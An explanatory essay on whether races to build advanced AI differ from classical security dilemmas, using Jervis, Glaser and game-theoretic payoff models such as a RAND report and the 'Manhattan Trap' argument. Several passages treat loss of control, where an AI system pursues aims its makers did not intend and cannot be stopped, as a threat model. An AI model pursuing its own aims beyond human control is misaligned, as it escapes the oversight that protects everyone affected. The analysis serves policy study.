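# Whether AI Races Differ Fundamentally from Classical Security Dilemmas

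## What is a security dilemma, and how does an AI race resemble one?

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to reach a level of AI capability first, in which slowing down for safety means losing ground. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of it. A security dilemma, a much older concept from international relations, is a situation in which the steps one side takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so all may arm even though none wants to attack. Scholars disagree about whether an AI race is another security dilemma or a problem that the older theory does not cover.

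Those who see the AI race as a familiar problem often begin by rejecting the phrase "AI arms race". According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), the defense analyst Paul Scharre argues that AI competition does not meet the standard test for an arms race, because AI is a diffuse, general-purpose technology, nobody can count it the way they count missiles, and military spending on it grows far more slowly than budgets do in real arms races. He thinks it looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that most scholars also would not call AI competition as a whole an arms race, though they accept that a broad technology race can include an arms race in military applications.

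In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify two dangers familiar from past arms races and one that is new. A country that races may lose, and the race may start a war. The new danger is that humanity may lose control of its future to machines far more intelligent than people, and they call any analysis that leaves this out "drastically incomplete". Others think the size of the prize is what makes an AI race new. Some advocates of racing argue that whoever leads in AI first will gain advantages that compound until nobody can catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) summarizes their reasoning as "win the race or lose everything", but argues that a country which seeks security through unrestrained AI dominance ends up more vulnerable. The theory of the security dilemma grew from the same idea, that trying to become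 safer can make a country less safe.

### The spiral of mutual fear

John Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Herz started from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above the competing groups. Such groups must worry that others will attack, dominate or annihilate them, so each gathers power to escape the power of the rest. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst too. Since no group can ever feel entirely safe, the process has no natural stopping point, and Herz called it a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". The circle can arise even if no group wants conquest. Herz was writing in the first years of the atomic age and argued that the atomic standoff, rather than being a new problem, was the extreme form of a dilemma as old as history.

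In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) developed the idea into a theory of when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. Within a country, he observed, people can bar their windows or move to a safer street, and only criminals have reason to mind. States seldom have such harmless options. Britain was an island that depended on trade, so it needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that strong could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis judged this half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain,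 but the British often overlooked what German leaders knew well, that in any quarrel Britain could take German colonies and trade hostage.

Jervis argued that much of the trouble comes from leaders failing to imagine how their own arms look to other countries. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and that any country that felt threatened by it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. Leaders who reason this way treat every objection as evidence that the objector has aggressive plans. Jervis also described the opposite mistake, which British governments made in the 1930s. They thought Germany was merely aggrieved and, anxious not to provoke it, treated Hitler as an insecure defender of the status quo.

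*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) restates the theory and identifies gaps in it. Suppose state A arms and state B arms in reply. If B's new weapons merely cancel A's, A is no less safe than before either state armed. Both have wasted money, but this does not explain why they would end up in greater danger. Jervis had written that states assume the worst when they cannot read each other's motives. Glaser objected that a state which has learned nothing new has no reason to change its estimate, and argued that a buildup itself provides new information. He distinguishes states that seek only security from "greedy" states, which want to expand for other reasons. If B thinks A may already feel secure, A's decision to arm anyway is evidence of greed, and B has good reason to fear A more than before. Two states that want only safety can therefore frighten each other while reasoning correctly,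 a result Glaser draws partly from formal work by Andrew Kydd.

The distinction matters for policy. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) notes that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it with more military strength and clearer resolve. He considers an insecure state the harder case because the security dilemma applies. In *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Booth and Wheeler (2008) build the uncertainty into the definition. Leaders first face a dilemma of interpretation, over whether the other side's preparations are defensive or offensive, and then a dilemma of response, over whether to deter or reassure. Once leaders conclude that a rival is a definite threat, Booth and Wheeler call the situation a "strategic challenge" rather than a security dilemma. They call the spiral between peaceful parties the security paradox, and complain that many writers confuse it with the security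 dilemma.

### Two games

Jervis expressed the problem through two simple games. Each of two players either cooperates, which in an arms competition means keeping arms low, or defects, which means arming. Jervis labeled the four possible outcomes with the player's own move first. In CC both cooperate, and in DD both defect. In DC the player exploits a cooperative rival, and in CD the player cooperates alone and is exploited. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

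The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who all keep their posts will catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, that hunter eats a little and the others get nothing. In the matrix below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is the worst, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

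This game has two equilibria, because a player who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 if both were cooperating and from 2 to 1 if both were defecting. Everyone prefers the stag, but hunters who distrust each other will hunt rabbits instead, and each hunter's choice is sensible given what the others do.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The game dates from about 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story for an audience of psychologists.

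| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that exploiting a cooperative rival now ranks first and mutual cooperation second. If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would be better off if they both cooperated.

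Trusting B can give A a reason to cooperate in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. If we treat the ranks as amounts and let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will cooperate, then in the stag hunt A can expect 1 + 3p from cooperating and 2 + p from defecting. A should therefore cooperate whenever p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can expect 1 + 2p from cooperating and 2 + 2p from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of p.

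The same calculation shows why Jervis thought that the harm a state suffers by cooperating alone "most strongly drives the security dilemma". If that payoff in the stag hunt falls from 1 to −5 and the others stay the same, A must be more than seven-eighths sure that B will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. In Jervis's version, a starving hunter will chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts the others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to show itself, but Austria had strong powers on every side and could not. American officials debating the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a crash program believed that the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates held that catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

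Jervis used both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, defection is the only rational choice. If the players meet repeatedly, with no fixed end, each can gain more from continued cooperation than from a single act of exploitation, and Jervis thought the game could then be analyzed in much the same terms as a stag hunt. Inspection helps because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones also helps because neither side risks much on any single step. Even with these measures, leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to today's peaceful intentions, a difficulty the hunters do not face.

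The game a state is playing may also depend on its opponent. Glaser argued that a state that wants only security has stag hunt preferences toward another such state, but prisoner's dilemma preferences toward a greedy one, because expanding against the greedy state would make it safer. Some game theorists among Glaser's colleagues objected that payoffs should stay fixed whoever the opponent is. Changing the payoffs in another way gives a third game, Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Each player does best to give way if it expects the other to stand firm, so each tries to convince the other that it will never yield.

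Analysts can also overlook a possible outcome before they rank the others. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border that compared what would happen if Britain built alone, Russia built alone, or both built. It recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### Offense, defense and what rivals can tell apart

Jervis argued that the payoffs depend heavily on two features of military technology and geography. One is the offense-defense balance, or how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with current technology. Suppose that 50 cents spent on defense offsets each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. If one side adds 100 million dollars of arms, the other restores its safety with 50 million, the first replies with 25 million, and the increases keep shrinking as their total approaches 200 million.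 If the offset instead costs a dollar and a half, the increases grow from 100 million to 150 million to 225 million, and nothing in the exchange itself stops them. The balance also affects how much a state gains by striking first, which matters most in a crisis. When that advantage is large, tension alone can push peaceful states into war because waiting is riskier than attacking.

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) reaches similar results with a formal model. It shows that as the balance moves from an extreme advantage for defense to an extreme advantage for offense, the equilibrium changes from certain peace to certain war. Even where peace holds, states grow steadily worse off as attack becomes easier, because they must spend more of their wealth on arms to deter each other.

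Leaders' beliefs about the offense-defense balance can matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914, Bismarck's short, easy victories had persuaded Europe that the attacker would win. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of invading.

The other feature is distinguishability, meaning whether others can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one by looking at it. Fortresses and fixed guns can keep an army out but are no use for invading another country. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which hampered both invasions of Russia and Russian attacks abroad. When defensive and offensive forces are distinguishable, peaceful states can recognize each other, an aggressor's purchases give others warning, and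 governments have an obvious treaty to sign, a ban on offensive weapons. In practice, the distinction is often unclear. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Jervis conceded that no simple definition would sort every weapon, but thought that one could often judge whether a given weapon was more useful for attack or for defense.

Jervis combined the two variables into four possible situations.

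| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell defensive from offensive measures | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must act like aggressors | A security dilemma remains, but states may find compatible ways to be safe |
| Others can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; its preparation gives warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, largely because of what its leaders believed. Jervis judges that most periods of history resemble the case in which defense has the advantage but armies and mobile guns can be used to attack or defend. The first decade of the twentieth century would have been the doubly stable case if governments had understood their weapons.

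### Second strike and mutual assured destruction

Jervis placed nuclear weapons near the defensive end of the scale, even though no army or shield can stop a large missile attack. His reason was second strike, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. If enough of a country's weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker, then attacking makes no sense. When both sides have this ability, each can destroy the other's cities in retaliation, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction.

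Jervis described mutual vulnerability as "the equivalent of the primacy of the defense", because it has the same effects as a strong fortress on each side of a border. Both sides can be secure at once, and at low cost. The United States was spending less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. A country with a secure second strike can ignore most changes in its rival's forces, because protecting retaliatory weapons costs far less than threatening them. In a crisis, neither side gains by firing first.

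Deterrence also reverses which weapons count as offensive and which as defensive. A shield over a country's cities counts as offensive because it would let that country attack without fear of retaliation, which was one rationale for the treaty that limited anti-missile defenses. Missiles on submarines count as defensive. In the 1970s they probably lacked the accuracy to destroy many military targets, and they were not suited to hunting other submarines, so one side could build more of them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Accurate land-based missiles with several warheads each do endanger it, since a few of them can destroy many of the rival's missiles in their silos. Jervis warned that if both superpowers came to rely on these, they could recreate the doubly dangerous situation. The stability therefore depends on which weapons the two sides build, and it covers only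 the homeland. Disputes over other interests continue as contests over which side will run the greater risk.

### The parts of an AI race

In most accounts of an AI race, the players are the United States, China, and the companies that build the systems. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed that the United States set up a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who report this proposal, doubt that China is yet intent on racing to superintelligence, so the players may disagree about whether a race is under way.

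Each side can race, which means developing AI as fast as possible, or show restraint by slowing down, pausing or spending more on safety. The payoffs depend on two possible outcomes that have no exact counterpart in the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany. One is a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its holder can overrule every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it.

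| Outcome | In an arms competition | In an AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (CC) | Both keep arms low | Both show restraint; capability comes later, with more work on safety |
| Exploit the other (DC) | Arm while the rival does not | Race alone and gain a lead, perhaps a decisive advantage |
| Cooperate alone (CD) | Stay weak while the rival arms | Show restraint alone and fall behind, perhaps for good |
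| Both defect (DD) | Arms race and a high risk of war | Both race, with less care over safety and some risk of war and of loss of control |

Jervis's two variables also have counterparts in an AI race: whether advanced AI favors attackers, and how much rivals can see of each other's work. Some models of the race add features of patent contests, in which the first to finish gains most and nobody knows how far away the finish is. Which game the race resembles still depends on how governments and companies rank the four outcomes, which these parallels don't establish. The race is a stag hunt if they would rather share restraint than win alone, and a prisoner's dilemma if they would rather win alone and fear falling behind more than they fear a race.

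## What would count as a fundamental difference?

People who call the AI race new often mean that the stakes are larger or that AI adds something no arms race ever had, rather than that the ranking of the four outcomes is different.

### Three possible answers

An AI race may have the same structure as a classical security dilemma and differ only in the size of its payoffs. Suppose a government ranks the possible outcomes as Britain did in its naval race with Germany, but thinks losing would be ten times as bad. It would need more trust in its rival before holding back, but the existing theory would explain its choice without changes.

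The race may also be a different game from the one people usually have in mind, but still one that textbooks cover. If leaders came to fear loss of control so much that they would rather lose the race than have both sides race, a prisoner's dilemma would become Chicken, which strategists used to study nuclear crises during the Cold War. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as Chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

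Finally, an AI race may include a kind of player that no classical model has. Jervis's players are governments, and their fleets and missiles have no aims of their own. An AI system that pursued its own aims would be another player, one that neither government controlled, and a two-player payoff table leaves it out. Its presence would make the race fundamentally different in the strict sense. A larger prize alone, which many people cite as the new feature, would only increase the payoffs.

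To tell these answers apart, one can compare an AI race with older rivalries by asking how each side ranks the possible outcomes, how its behavior responds to change, and which remedies work.

### The order of the payoffs

If the sides in two situations rank the outcomes in the same order, the situations have the same pure-strategy Nash equilibria, in which each side picks one action instead of leaving the choice to chance. This is because whether a side gains by changing its move depends only on which of two outcomes it ranks higher, not by how much. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, applies this to relations between states, arguing that only the order of preferences matters in a game played once.

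Because only the order matters, one can list every possible game. In 1966 the game theorists Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer did this for games with two players, two choices each and no ties. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 tables. Swapping the rows or the columns of a table only relabels the choices, so each game appears four times and 144 remain. Of these, 12 are symmetric, with both players in the same position. The other 132 form 66 pairs that differ only in which player has which role, so there are 12 + 66 = 78 distinct games.

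Four of the symmetric games come up repeatedly in writing on arms races. One is the prisoner's dilemma, and each of the other three differs from it only by a swap of two neighboring outcomes in the players' rankings.

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Change from the prisoner's dilemma | Pure-strategy equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | DC, CC, DD, CD | None | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | CC, DC, DD, CD | Top two swapped | Both cooperate, or both defect |
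| Chicken | DC, CC, CD, DD | Bottom two swapped | One defects and the other cooperates |
| Deadlock | DC, DD, CC, CD | Middle two swapped | Both defect |

In Deadlock, both sides prefer an arms race to arms control, so no arms control deal would benefit both. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that scholars who see a conflict should suspect Deadlock before they ask why cooperation failed. Both sides race in the equilibrium of either Deadlock or the prisoner's dilemma, so an observer cannot tell from the race alone which game they are playing.

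According to *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, the only formal requirement for an arms race is that each side prefers mutual escalation to reducing its arms alone. Half of the 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes meet this requirement, and the two sides need not share the same ranking. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) studied races that arise from several such rankings. They left out Chicken because they thought it too unstable to describe years of continual arming. Some of the games they excluded can still produce arms races when the sides have imperfect information. The term "arms race" has therefore never referred to a single game, and an AI race that turned out not to be a prisoner's dilemma could still resemble many past races.

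The order of the payoffs needs its own evidence because it can't be inferred from behavior alone. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that many people can be building AI fast without it being in their own interest to do so. Grace compares them to cities that each haul a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a payoff table in which only the order of the numbers matters. The table is a prisoner's dilemma under the assumptions of those who favor racing. The paper argues that they underrate the dangers of racing and overrate its benefits, and that racing is therefore not in a country's own interest.

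### How behavior responds to change

When players are unsure of each other or meet repeatedly, the size of the payoffs matters as well as their order. A further test is to change one condition, hold the rest fixed, and see in which direction behavior changes. If it changes in the same direction in an AI race and an older rivalry, the older theory is at least a useful guide to the AI race.

In Chicken, the drivers crash only if neither swerves, so a worse crash gives each more reason to swerve. Mutual assured destruction relies on similar reasoning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an existential danger need not restrain countries racing to build AGI. If nearly all the benefit goes to the winner and the catastrophe strikes everyone, a country that stops while its rival continues gives up that benefit and remains in danger, so it would rather take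 a slim chance of surviving as the winner. If this is right, a central prediction of nuclear deterrence, that the threat of a worse disaster encourages restraint, fails for AI. The argument depends heavily on how much safety a country can gain by stopping alone.

A larger prize for winning alone is less useful for distinguishing AI races from classical security dilemmas, because classical theory already predicts that it will make restraint harder. In a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, raising the reward for exploiting a cooperative rival from 3 to 5 produces a prisoner's dilemma. Oye, following Jervis, describes the reverse, in which larger gains from cooperation turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

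The effect of better information is harder to predict. Inspection usually calms an arms rivalry, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that verifying AGI research would slow the race during development and cause instability near the end, when one side might break out. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, replies in effect that speed is the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Both could be partly right, since transparency can prevent miscalculation but does not make hurried work safer.

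### Which remedies work

Two rivalries can both end in mutual defection and still need different remedies. Suppose the players can exchange cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't change the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to cooperate changes nothing, because each player does better by defecting even if it trusts the other. In a stag hunt, if A believes B's promise, A does best to cooperate, and B then does best to keep the promise. Talk can therefore lead both players to cooperate. It can also fail, because even a hunter who plans to chase a rabbit has reason to promise cooperation, since he gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 if the other also chases a rabbit. A government that sees the AI race as a stag hunt has good reason to pursue talks, while one that sees a prisoner's dilemma will also want inspections and penalties.

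Threats of retaliation need repeated play. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate until one defects, after which both defect in every later round, and let d be the chance that each round is followed by another. Steady cooperation pays 3 a round. Defecting pays 4 once and 2 a round from then on. The threat works if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d/(1 − d),

which means that d must be at least one half. If exploiting the other player pays 10 instead of 4, d must be at least seven-eighths. The order of the payoffs is the same in both cases, so even "the same game with other numbers" can be much harder to manage.

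Oye finds that repetition also helps in the stag hunt but may hurt in Chicken, where a driver may refuse to swerve today so that the other will swerve next time. Repetition helps only if one round does not greatly change the payoffs of the next. Military budgets roughly meet this condition, but a surprise attack does not when offense has the advantage, because the victim may have few options left. An AI race that gave one side a decisive advantage would resemble the surprise attack. Threats of later retaliation would then fail, but for a reason Oye had already described in 1985.

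Downs and colleagues examined three ways to slow an arms race: unilateral action, formal negotiation and tacit bargaining, in which a state tries to influence its rival through actions instead of words. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* cites a 1985 proposal by the American physicist Richard Garwin. The United States would temporarily send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, put half its strategic bombers in storage and pile 20 meters of earth over half its Minuteman silos. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the cuts would become permanent.

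A comparable gesture in AI would be harder to check. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical and inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards that make military systems recognizable. Their argument is strong evidence that arms control would need a different form, but the obstacle they describe is an extreme case of poor distinguishability, one of Jervis's two variables.

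### Limits of the tests

A model's assumptions can determine its conclusion in advance. Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, took formulas for how states value different levels of arms from a standard family of arms-race equations and worked out which games they could produce. Neither of the two specific formulas could yield the equilibrium outcomes of a stag hunt, so a researcher who starts from either one rules out those outcomes before looking at any evidence.

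Models of AI can be just as sensitive to their assumptions. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers two parties that each decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors. When the risk parameter r is 1/4, starting benefits both, and at 3/4 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 3/2, starting harms even the party that starts. One simple set of payoffs that fits this pattern gives each party 1 for starting and subtracts r from both parties' payoffs for every start. A party that starts alone then gets 1 − r, and the other gets −r. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, and if neither does, each gets 0. At r = 3/2, holding back is better whatever the other party does. But if two starts are no more dangerous than one, each party gets 1 − r when both start, and the same value of r gives a stag hunt, in which holding back is better only if the other party also holds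 back, so the parties need to trust each other.

A flexible enough theory can also be made to fit any case. In *On the Proper Use of Game-Theoretic Models in Conflict Studies*, Slantchev (2017) takes up Richard Rumelt's complaint that game theorists could explain even a bank president who set his own trousers on fire in the street, and shows how they could do it. If customers cannot see which banks are solvent, and burning his trousers hurts the president of a solvent bank less than it hurts the president of a failing one, then the fire is a credible signal that the bank is sound. The same model seems sensible if the fire is relabeled a public audit, and we cannot tell from the mathematics which label fits the world.

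Writing an AI race as a game shows very little. Calling the race "reducible" to a known problem should mean that an existing model of arms races, deterrence or network security correctly predicts its equilibria, its responses to change and which remedies would work, without adding a new player or move to make the model fit. A looser standard is too easy to meet because there are so many possible games. Williams calculated that giving each player in Rapoport and Guyer's games just one more choice raises the number of possible games from 78 to nearly two billion.

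### Evidence from history and experiments

Historical comparison can show what rivals did when they faced similar choices, and which remedies they tried. Downs and colleagues drew their cases from arms races that did not end in war, and cite the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of eight. The list includes Argentina and Chile from 1890 to 1902, and Britain and Germany from 1898 to 1912. Britain and Germany were at war by 1914, so even whether a race ended peacefully can depend on where the historian stops. None of these races involved weapons that might pursue aims of their own, so history is a much better test of claims about bargaining and fear of falling behind than of claims about loss of control.

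Experiments can change one condition at a time. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a race in which a safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate payoff but raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe moves. People were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had chosen one, and exploratory analysis suggested that falling behind encouraged unsafe play.

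This supports the familiar idea that fear of a rival makes people take risks, but it can't show how people respond to a disaster that affects everyone, because players' unsafe moves endangered only their own winnings. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same kind of race adopted more extreme policies than people did, which makes them poor substitutes for human participants.

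## Is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Several researchers have modeled an AI race by assigning payoffs to its four possible outcomes. In the simplest of these models, two countries choose once, at the same time, whether to race. The race is a prisoner's dilemma under some payoffs and a stag hunt under others. Which one it is depends mostly on whether a country that races alone gains more from its better chance of winning than it loses from the danger that racing creates for everyone, itself included.

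### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country either keeps a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. The winner receives A, and the other country receives B, which is normally lower but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as new weapons of mass destruction, war between great powers and loss of control.

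If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, one country's expected payoffs for a small and a larger cost are as follows.

| Outcome | Expected payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Both keep to the baseline | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |
| Keep to the baseline alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 2.6 | 0.6 |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and winning instead of losing is worth A − B. It also brings on the cost c. Accelerating therefore pays if

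(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With these numbers, the left side is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. When c is 1, accelerating alone yields 7.4, more than the 6 from mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, accelerating alone yields only 5.4, so the game is a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game" for this case.

If the rival accelerates, both countries suffer c either way, so accelerating is better by 2.4 however large c is. In this model, mutual restraint is stable if the danger is large enough, but holding back alone is never sensible.

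Even in the stag hunt, a country needs a good deal of trust in its rival to hold back. When c is 3, holding back gains it 0.6 if the rival also holds back and loses it 2.4 if the rival accelerates. It should hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure the rival will too, because at 80 percent the expected gain (0.8 × 0.6) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 2.4). The required confidence is 2.4 divided by c, so it falls to 20 percent when c is 12.

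Factors other than danger can also change the game. If rushing saved so little time that x was 0.4, the gain from accelerating would shrink to 0.8, and even a cost of 1 would produce a stag hunt. A deal that shared the benefits of AGI widely enough to raise B from 2 to 8 would also produce one. In a repeated version of the model, the returns from ordinary AI progress on the way to AGI also affect which game the players face.

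### How likely doom must be

The cost c combines how bad a disaster would be with how likely it is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, separates the two. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it first and keeps control, that side gets W and the other gets −W. With probability q, the side that builds it first loses control, and both get D, the negative payoff from doom. If both build it, each is equally likely to finish first.

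Building alone pays (1 − q)W + qD, while a shared pause pays 0. Building alone stops being attractive once q passes

W / (W + |D|).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. It falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

Suppose winning the race (W) is worth 10 and doom (D) is worth −90. At a 5 percent chance of doom, a side gets 5 if it builds alone, 0 if both pause, −4.5 if both build and −14 if it pauses alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paused. At a 20 percent chance, a side gets −10 if it builds alone, −18 if both build and −26 if it pauses alone. Pausing together is still worth 0 and is now the best outcome, but building is still the better response if the other side builds, so the game is a stag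 hunt.

This model has the same structure as the RAND game, though it uses different symbols. In both, racing gives a side a gain at its rival's expense but also harms both sides equally, and the type of game changes when the harm exceeds the gain.

The loss from coming second does not appear in the threshold, so the post correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But such fear can make the stag hunt much harder to solve. In the example with a 20 percent chance of doom, a side should pause if it is at least about 44 percent sure that the other will. If the loss from coming second were 50 instead of 10, it would need to be about 71 percent sure. Jervis had the same effect in mind when he blamed the security dilemma chiefly on the harm of cooperating when the other side does not. If coming second does little harm and doom is very unlikely,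 both sides may prefer a race to a pause, and the game is Deadlock.

The author believes that the heads of the leading AI companies already hold views that make an agreement possible, and notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. But someone who accepts a 10 percent chance of doom reaches the threshold only if they also think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

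### Whether the case for racing undercuts itself

One can also argue for a stag hunt without estimating the chance of doom. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two premises they find in the case for an American race to superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. They try to show that together these premises make racing a mistake.

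If superintelligence could cancel out a nuclear deterrent, a rival that understood this would see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was complete. Even if the project survived, rivals could copy or match gradual improvements, so only a sudden jump in capability would be likely to give a decisive advantage, and that would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. If the state that built the system lost control of it, a system able to defeat any army would threaten that state too. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign powers, and the United States could lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

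Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think inspections could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

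Another of their examples shows how such a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will build, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. If inspections lowered the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the same government would hold back.

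The argument's weak point is its assumption that governments care only about survival. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake, the kind Glaser calls greedy, can believe in a decisive advantage and still prefer to race alone. The argument works well against people who defend racing as self-protection, but it can't be used to determine what the US and Chinese governments want. The payoff of 2 for racing alone is illustrative rather than estimated.

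Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, base the case for a stag hunt on shared gains instead of shared danger. One country can use an AI model without leaving less of it for others. For example, anyone can download and run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases. Babic and Wong argue that the United States and China would both benefit from commercial development and from preventing mistakes that could escalate into conflict. This argument is persuasive for consumer products but less so for the decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman discuss, because two countries cannot both have such an advantage over each other. The United States and China could therefore be in a stag hunt over trade and a prisoner's dilemma over weapons.

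### When one country is ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each either race or pause. One country, the frontrunner, can be more capable than the other, the laggard. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner takes. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, based on surveys of AI researchers, while a winner that paused has none. A country that pauses can still get to superintelligence first, so pausing resembles slow and careful development more than a complete stop.

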